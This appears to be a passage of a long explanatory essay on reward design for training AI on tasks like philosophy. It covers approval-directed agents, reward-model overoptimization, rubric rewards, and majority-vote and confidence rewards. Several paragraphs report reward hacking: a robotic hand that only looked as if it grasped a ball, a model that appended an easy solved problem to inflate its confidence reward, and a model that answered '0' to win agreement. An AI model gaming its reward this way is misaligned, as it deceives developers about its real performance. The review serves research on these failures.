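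Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. If a learner's value estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions it values most, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. They note that if the predictor instead guesses each choice with a fixed accuracy, it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem where taking one box earns more.

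The theorem covers learners that estimate the value of each action. The researchers left policy-gradient methods, the kind used to train language models, to later work. But the result shows that an agent trained on its winnings can learn either answer, depending on how the predictor works, and neither outcome establishes which choice is rational.

### When the judge's philosophy becomes the reward

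An essay about free will doesn't produce a measurable reward, so a judge would have to score it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses what happens when an overseer scores an agent's choices, such as which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the agent's own view of rational choice determines what it does, whereas if the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's view determines it.

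With the original prizes and a predictor that is 99% accurate, an overseer who treats the choice as evidence about the prediction would score taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. An overseer who considers only what the choice can cause would assign the million the same probability, x, whichever choice the agent makes. The scores would then be $1,000,000x for one box and $1,000,000x + $1,000 for both. An agent that maximizes its score will take one box under the first overseer and both under the second, even if that goes against its own decision theory.

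Judges of essays could have the same effect. If compatibilists tend to score arguments for compatibilism higher, a model with mostly compatibilist judges will learn to defend it. Adding judges with other views might balance this bias, but it wouldn't show which view is right.

Judges can also mistake persuasiveness for quality. Suppose an essay's score is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, which follow independent bell curves. If both have the same standard deviation, quality accounts, on average, for half of a high-scoring essay's lead over the mean. If persuasiveness has twice the standard deviation, quality accounts for a fifth. Good arguments are often more convincing, which would make the score more useful, but a model trained on approval can raise its score through either quality or persuasiveness. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai hopes that people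 will understand philosophical reasoning well enough for AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

A reader of Dai's comparison with hands objected that the problem isn't specific to philosophy. The reader argued that a model trained on human approval might also propose economic policies that look good but do harm, so researchers should work on evaluation in general. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but might make philosophical mistakes permanent, for example by using AI to lock in their current values.

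That reply shows why philosophy might deserve priority, but not that its evaluation problem is different in kind. A general solution would presumably help philosophy too. Still, a bad argument about free will may never have consequences that reveal the mistake, while a bad economic policy may eventually cause measurable unemployment.

A more optimistic reply is that people can often recognise good reasoning that they couldn't have produced. Carlsmith wants to use this ability by having the best human philosophers evaluate models' work. He also wants AI to help them judge work beyond their own ability. Researchers have proposed debate between models as one way to do this. Dai answers that human judgements don't seem to be a safe target for a system much more capable than the judges.

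### Disagreement about what to reward

A list of criteria might reduce the effect of each judge's opinions, but philosophers would first have to agree on the criteria. *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (Restall, 2025) summarises the standards of Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford. Williamson prefers precision and rigour to depth, recommends formal models where possible, and wants philosophers to accept constraints from other fields.

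Restall, who is also a logician, appreciates much about these standards. But he disputes some of Williamson's conclusions, such as the claim that everything exists necessarily. He argues that Williamson reaches them partly through an unusual understanding of logic and meaning, and that a more orthodox understanding undermines the arguments. So even two logicians who value rigour can disagree about what a rigorous argument establishes.

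Others disagree about the aims of philosophy. Discussing Williamson's book *Doing Philosophy* in the magazine *The Philosopher*, Amanda McBride questions whether good philosophy has to involve intense criticism. She describes a community group in which people think through an issue together and often admit that they were wrong. Williamson replies that clear criticism helps people learn, and that wrong answers about how to live can ruin lives.

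The 2020 survey also asked philosophers which methods are the most useful or important. About 50% endorsed relying on intuitions and 29% rejected it. For experimental philosophy, which often surveys people's reactions to philosophical cases, 33% were in favour and 36% against. Formal methods had more support, with 56% in favour and 13% against. Some standards are still usable, since nearly everyone counts an obvious logical error as a fault. But because philosophers disagree about methods, a developer who gives rigour, originality and intuitive appeal different weights is taking a side in a philosophical dispute.

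### Is philosophy a science like any other?

Williamson's view of philosophy challenges the whole argument. He writes in The Philosopher that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science. Philosophers of justice, for example, study justice itself, not just the word or the concept. He mainly compares philosophy to mathematics, which is very reliable without experiments. Mathematicians prove theorems from first principles, but they justify the principles themselves by how well they unify earlier mathematics. Williamson thinks philosophers compare theories in a similar way. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree far more than mathematicians do.

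*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if philosophy has no special method, as Williamson holds, a system that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy. Williamson also thinks that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than a few great leaps. If so, many copies of a model could work on separate parts of a problem at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

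Dai replies that people have formal models of mathematics and science but nothing comparable for philosophy. Logic and set theory define exactly what counts as a proof. Solomonoff induction is an idealised model of scientific reasoning in which every hypothesis is a computer program. Shorter programs start with a higher probability, and observations then change the probabilities. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the model specifies how evidence should affect belief. Dai argues that if philosophy were just another science, people should understand its methods about as well as they understand those of science.

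Another reader suggests that the difference arises because geometers define points and lines and then move on to proofs, while philosophers also have to ask whether their definitions are right. The post's author answers that all sciences use words and concepts that might be misleading, so this is a difference of degree.

Williamson's comparison shows that a field can be reliable without experiments, but it gives much less support to the idea that AI can learn philosophy the way it learns mathematics. A proof checker can score a million attempted proofs without anyone settling which first principles are best, whereas philosophers often argue about the first principles themselves. Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is a science, developers would still have no program to score philosophical arguments.

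### Reasoning that people would endorse on reflection

Carlsmith suggests that AI should aim to do what he calls human-like philosophy, meaning philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. His reason is that some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer, yet people may still care how an AI system answers them.

One common method is to look for a reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the 2020 survey, 63% of philosophers would divert it, which fits the principle of saving as many lives as possible. But the same principle requires pushing a man off a footbridge if his body would stop the trolley, and 56% of philosophers would not push him. Someone who holds the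 principle and both judgements has to change something. For example, they can give up the principle, accept that pushing is right, or add a rule against using a person as a means of stopping the trolley. They then test the revised view on further cases.

People who begin with the same judgements can make different changes, so reflective equilibrium needn't give a single result. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also warned against making it part of the definition of good philosophy, since some philosophers think the method is mistaken.

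What developers could do about a missing reward depends on why it is missing. Sometimes the question has no correct answer. Carlsmith gives the example of a self-replicating pattern in a simple computer simulation, which may be neither definitely alive nor definitely not alive. If a developer rewarded only "yes" or only "no", the model would learn an arbitrary convention. A good response might instead explain why neither answer is correct.

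In other cases there may be a fact that no one knows how to check, such as whether fish are conscious. In the survey, 65% of philosophers thought that at least some fish are conscious, and 15% rejected this. If developers used the majority view as a label, the label might be wrong, but a later discovery could correct it.

There are also standards that people can discover only by reflecting. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people can't say exactly when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. They could judge more cases after careful thought, which would provide some feedback, but slowly. A very capable AI might also face situations too complicated to explain to anyone, and people's answers might depend on how the AI presented the question.

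Philosophers often disagree about which of these situations they are in. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. In the survey, 38% of philosophers thought it was definitely true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which, and 29% thought it was neither. The split over moral facts leads to the same disagreement about ethics, since those who deny such facts think there are no correct answers to put in an answer key.

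Carlsmith expects very advanced AI to be capable of human-like philosophy, but he thinks getting it to actually reason that way is harder. He proposes training models on examples of people applying their principles to unfamiliar cases, and studying how models reflect when given the chance.

Dai objects that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce all the traditions or find some compromise, and he finds none of these options attractive. Carlsmith accepts that someone must decide whose philosophy an AI should follow, just as someone must decide whose values it should serve. His target therefore doesn't require objective answers, but developers would still have to choose whose reflection counts and find a way to predict where it would lead.

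### What logic, counterexamples and models can check

Philosophy does have some partial signals. The most precise is logical validity, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Once someone has translated an argument into formal logic, a program can check this. But consider two short arguments:

- If earlier events fix every choice, no one is free. Earlier events do fix every choice. Therefore no one is free.
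- If earlier events fix every choice, no one is free. Some people are free. Therefore earlier events don't fix every choice.

Both arguments are valid, so a program that checks validity would give them the same score. They share their first premise, and the dispute is about which second premise to accept. The argument "People are free, therefore people are free" is also valid, so a model rewarded only for validity could earn its reward by writing nothing else. The program also can't check whether the translation into logic kept the original meaning.

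A consistency check can reject an essay whose claims can't all be true, such as one that says no one is ever to blame for anything and then blames judges for harsh sentences. It can't rank consistent positions, and every main view about free will has a consistent version. Training on this check would also favor essays that say little, since an essay with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict itself. The check isn't completely neutral either, because 12% of philosophers in the survey thought some contradictions are true.

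A single counterexample can refute a general claim. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used counterexamples against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he seems to be right only by luck.

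The case doesn't show what definition should replace the old one. In the survey, 32% of philosophers favoured another analysis of knowledge and 31% thought knowledge has no analysis. 24% still accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, even though Chalmers gives its rejection as an example of wide agreement. A program can't settle the matter by checking the logic, because the counterexample works only if Smith's belief isn't knowledge, and someone has to judge that.

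Philosophers can use formal models to work out exactly what a set of assumptions implies. Bell and colleagues proved that only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable in their version of Newcomb's problem, so a program could reject an essay that contradicted this result. But decision theorists still dispute whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, and a program couldn't use the proof to score an essay's answer to that question.

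Developers could combine these checks to train a model to avoid some clear mistakes. But once all of the model's essays about free will pass every check, they all get the same reward and training stops improving them, even if one is much better than the rest.

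## Human preferences, model judges and rubrics as rewards

A reader may prefer one of two essays about free will even when both pass every logical check. Developers can turn such preferences into a reward by training a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which essay a reader would choose. The reward model can then score as many new essays as training requires. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train chatbots on requests whose answers no rule can score.

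### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, r. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. Suppose someone picks B, which had a predicted probability of 27%. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, A's score falls by 0.73 and B's rises by 0.73, so B now has the higher score. If the person had picked A, each score would have moved by only 0.27. When three out of four people prefer A, the scores settle about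 1.1 apart.

The formula assumes that all answers lie on one scale. If people prefer A to B and B to C three times out of four, it predicts that they will prefer A to C nine times out of ten. If they prefer C to A instead, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores fits their choices.

A trained reward model's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, developers instead leave the language model unchanged, have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

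### Rising scores and falling quality

A reward model makes mistakes, and an answer can get a high score because of one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of such mistakes. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

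The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

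| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing the best-scoring of 24 million answers is no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

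Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in DeepSeek-R1's training. It had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

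Random error in the proxy would make quality rise more slowly than the score, as in the earlier example of quality and persuasiveness, but it wouldn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, the proxy may have learned to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those pairs, and the extra length no longer helps.

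The experiment leaves out another source of error: what people choose can differ from what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A proxy that perfectly predicted people's choices would still have rewarded this behavior.

### How much do more comparisons help?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

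Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. If K is the smaller of the two, more optimisation can help. If log M is smaller, only more comparisons can.

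They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but √log M fit the larger proxies better.

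Either way, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula on human preferences. They also chose among answers that a model had already written, rather than training a model against the proxy.

### Judges with a list of criteria

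A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. This avoids collecting new human comparisons. But model judges often favour longer answers, their own answers or whichever answer comes first.

A rubric gives the judge a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judgement answers a question such as "How good is this essay?" With an analytic rubric, the judge scores features such as clarity separately. An atomic rubric contains only yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the essay state a thesis?"

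Anisha Gunjal and colleagues brought rubrics into reinforcement learning with *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In their method, a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes criteria in four categories:

- **Essential:** facts or safety checks without which the answer fails.
- **Important:** key reasoning and completeness.
- **Optional:** style or extra depth.
- **Pitfall:** common mistakes and omissions.

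Each criterion k has a weight wₖ. A judge gives the answer a score sₖ on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score.

Experts can write the criteria instead. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. A good average score on it can hide dangerous answers. The best models' average doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

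Physicians can base many of their rubric criteria on medical evidence. For example, a rubric for responses to someone with chest pain can require advice to seek urgent care, because researchers have studied what happens to patients who are treated late.

### A rubric for an essay on free will

Suppose a model writes a 600-word essay arguing that people act freely when they do what they want. The essay considers the objection that a drug addict does what he wants but isn't free. It replies that the addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't, so he isn't doing what he really wants. A rubric could look like this:

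| Criterion | Category | Weight | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay has 500 to 700 words | Optional | 1 | a program |
| The opening states the thesis | Important | 2 | a judge |
| "Free" has the same meaning throughout | Essential | 3 | a judge, in most cases |
| The essay gives an objection and a reply | Important | 2 | a judge |
| The essay misreports no philosopher's view | Pitfall | 2 | a judge with the original texts |
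| The premises are plausible | Essential | 4 | no agreed check |
| The reply defeats the objection | Essential | 4 | no agreed check |
| The argument is new and important | Important | 2 | a search can find some earlier versions, but not judge importance |

The first five criteria are worth 10 of the 20 points, and a dull essay with a hopeless reply can earn all 10. Only the other three criteria could separate that essay from a brilliant one, but relying on them would make half the reward depend on the judge's own philosophy.

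For example, a judge can easily see that the essay replies to the objection about the addict. But a critic could answer that an addict who is glad to be addicted isn't free either, and a defender could insist that he is. To decide whether the reply defeats the objection, the judge has to take a side in the dispute the essay is about.

More detailed criteria don't avoid this problem. A judge can check whether the essay mentions the contented addict, but whoever writes that criterion has already decided that the case matters.

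### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, from researchers at Oxford and Microsoft, describes a method that adds criteria as training proceeds, without human labels or a stronger model as the judge. The method relies on the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes.

The researchers define this difference as V − G, where G is the average quality of a single answer from the model and V is the average quality of the answer the model picks as the best of N of its own. There is a generation–verification gap if V − G is above zero for some N. To test for a gap, they had Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters compare every pair of their own stories and pick the story with the most wins. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. The chosen stories won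 more than half the time even when N was 2, and they won more often as N grew. The larger model had the larger gap.

For two answers, the gap is the product of two quantities:

V − G = average difference in quality × judge's skill

Skill is the judge's chance of picking the better answer minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, choosing the judge's favourite gains (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04 on average over picking at random. The gain is zero if the stories are equally good or the judge is guessing. If the judge picks the worse story more often than not, the gain is negative, and a small training step towards its choices makes the average story worse.

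In training, the model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compared them in pairs. For each criterion, a story's reward was its share of wins:

reward = wins / 7

A story that beat five of the others earned about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the model can't raise every story's reward by learning a trick that impresses the judge.

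Training began with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. The researchers chose this interval after training models on single criteria. In those runs, the stories kept improving on the criterion being trained, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

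The researchers compared this with a version of *Rubrics as Rewards* that used a fixed rubric and absolute scores. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, while its win rate against the starting model fluctuated and stalled after a few hundred steps. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained stray non-English text. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 judged the stories, and the HealthBench columns show the improvement over the starting model on the full set and on a subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed:

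| Training | Stories: wins against starting model | HealthBench, full | HealthBench, confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – | – |
| Separate rubric for each question | – | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | +14.60% | +25.38% |

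Pairwise comparisons produced most of the benefit for fiction, while adding the criteria gradually produced most of it for health advice. The researchers suggest that a medical criterion, such as whether an answer lists side effects, is easier to score meaningfully on an absolute scale than one about plot. On HealthBench they used 13 general criteria and added one every 50 steps. The order of the criteria seems to matter little, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one on the fiction test.

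People also preferred the trained model's stories. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and chose the trained model's story over the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is the best evidence that the method did more than raise model judges' scores, although the annotators didn't compare these stories with those from the fixed-rubric version. The model judges weren't unanimous either. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but its average rubric score for them fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

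### Two other ways to limit exploitation

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model judge write new criteria for each pair of answers instead of using a fixed list. The judge describes how the two answers differ, then follows a general guideline to write weighted criteria about those differences. It gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program computes the weighted average. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, −1 and 2, the first answer wins by (3 − 2 + 2)/6 = 0.5. A program also checks requirements such as length and format, and adds or subtracts points.

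In training, the system judges each answer against one picked at random from its group, which takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Replacing an ordinary reward model with this system raised a large model's average over five tests from 68.4 to 71.3. Over two-thirds of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another test fell by a point.

Changing the criteria makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them, but the judge and its guideline stay the same throughout training. The developers also refined the guideline by testing how well the judge's verdicts matched about 2,000 human choices, so the system can inherit common human mistakes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may form a preference before it writes the criteria, and that it can't reliably check work beyond its ability.

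In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and left fewer decisions to the judge. When a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time on a clock, a language model only copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge assesses the remaining criteria against a written reference. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

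The system also hides information that could lead to undeserved credit. The model that copies the value can't see the correct answer, so it can't fill in the answer when the response leaves it out. Neither that model nor the judge sees the image, because they might then work out the answer themselves.

To test these precautions, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each type. The table shows how often the system wrongly gave credit:

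| Type of response | Full system | Correct answers visible | No checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Designed to fool the system | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference between them. Even the full system accepted nearly a fifth of the responses designed to fool it. With three sets of training data, the method led to average scores on 15 tests that were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than those from training that checked only final answers.

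For the essay on free will, Yu and colleagues' approach would have a program check the word count and could help with checking quotations. The judge would still have to assess the three disputed criteria without an agreed reference answer. Jia and colleagues' approach could produce more relevant questions about two competing essays, but the same judge would have to answer them.

### Why a small bias can take over

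A judge can rank new answers wherever it recognises quality better than chance. Training on these rankings can improve stories and make essays clearer and more careful. But no one can measure how well a judge tells good philosophical arguments from bad ones without already having a trusted way to tell them apart. The judge's verdicts on whether such arguments are good are therefore a proxy reward of unknown accuracy.

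Yu and colleagues note that a flawed rubric score only adds noise when developers test a fixed set of answers, but training on that score reinforces answers that exploit any consistent flaw.

Suppose a judge slightly prefers essays that quote Kant, even though the quotations don't make them better. Between two equally good essays, it picks the one with the quotation 60% of the time, so quoting Kant raises an essay's win rate by 0.1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* analyses an idealised form of training in which each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With the win rate as the reward and β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of a Kant quotation by about 1.105. If 1% of essays quote Kant at first, half of them do after 46 updates and over 99% do after 100.

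A reader who saw a few hundred of these essays would notice the pattern, and the developers could correct the judge. A bias towards a bad argument would be much harder to notice if the readers also found the argument convincing.

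## Signals from agreement, reference texts and debate

A judge's biases matter less if the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Developers have therefore tried rewarding things a program can measure, such as whether a model keeps reaching the same answer. In debate, a judge still decides, but only after two models argue against each other.

### Rewarding the most common answer

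Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model on questions without using their correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on 32 of the 64 answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four test sets rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly.

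Voting helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability p. The chance that most of 11 attempts are right is

P(at least 6 right) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
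|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

More votes make the majority answer worse on questions the model usually gets wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that these errors generally can't be identified without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority can look just as reliable as a right one.

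Training then reinforces the error. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) analyses an idealised update that multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would reach 80% after one update, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but by less.

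Training a model to always give its more common answer can raise its average score. Suppose it gets 70 questions right 60% of the time and another 30 right 40% of the time, for an average of 54%. After training, it will score 70%, but it will never again solve the 30 questions that it used to solve sometimes.

On one set of competition problems, a small model trained by Zuo and colleagues reached an average accuracy more than 20 percentage points above that of its initial majority vote. Training on one problem can evidently help with others. In a related experiment, He and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence on six problems where its highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

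Zuo and colleagues also offer an explanation they call the "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, the majority vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned 0.

This figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose the correct answer is 3 and the model's eight answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Voting correctly gives 0 to five of them, so five of the eight rewards are correct, but it rewards the three answers of 2 and makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer again. An answer key would give all eight attempts 0 and leave the model unchanged.

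### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, works on any text because it rewards the model's confidence in its own tokens:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ log(V · p)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives a token. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. The score is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61.

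Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with three different rewards, then tested it on mathematics and on two sets of programming tasks:

| Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Match with the answer key | 63.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Match with the most common answer | 63.6% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
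| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Some gains of this kind come from better formatting. A smaller model rose from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

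Confidence is also open to reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model in training learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this in their experiment.

### Early gains, then collapse

Longer training has usually ended badly. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. Voting initially performed as well as training with an answer key, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The confidence rewards failed in different ways. For example, multiplying token probabilities favoured very short answers, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition.

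They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its initial answer more probable, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested, while voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. A model can win every vote by giving the same answer to everything. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a case in which a model reasoned correctly but then gave the final answer "0", which it had learned to give for the sake of agreement.

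Several remedies use outside information. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) recommends using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks popular answers with external tools. Others change the internal signal. *Co-rewarding* compares answers across rephrased versions of a question, while *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares the confidence of different answers instead of maximising average confidence.

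He and colleagues found that training on few problems can also prevent collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to updates on different problems that push the model in a shared direction, and finds that larger training sets generally make collapse worse.

A program could reward a model's essays about free will for reaching the conclusion that most of them reach. If 60% of them defended compatibilism, training would push that share towards 100% without producing any new reason to accept compatibilism. A confidence reward would favour text to which the model assigns high probability, which is a poor indicator of whether an argument is good and new.

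### Reasoning towards a known good answer

Another approach uses a reference answer, but doesn't require the model's own answer to match it. In VeriFree, which Xiangxin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes its reasoning and the program then inserts the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the model gives to this answer after its reasoning:

reward = π(reference answer | question, reasoning)

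If one line of reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer to 80% and another lowers it to 5%, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.05. When there is only one correct answer and one way to write it, this reward equals the average pass-or-fail reward for the same reasoning over many sampled answers, and it is less noisy than grading sampled answers.

The probability of a long text is tiny because it is the product of the text's token probabilities. If each token in a 100-token reference has a probability of 0.5, the whole reference has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. RLPR, another method from 2025, averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.5 in this example. It then subtracts the average that the model would reach without any reasoning, so the reward reflects only what the reasoning adds.

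Related methods derive rewards from ordinary text. RLP has a model reason before predicting the next token of a document and rewards the reasoning for improving the prediction. In 2025, Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata applied a similar idea to fiction, rewarding plans that made the real next chapter of a book more probable. Readers generally preferred the chapters written from the resulting plans.

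In 2026 Ariel Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards based on likelihood. Only the logarithm of the reference answer's probability worked well on both short and long answers. But on long answers that no program could check, it did no better than ordinary supervised training on the reference answers.

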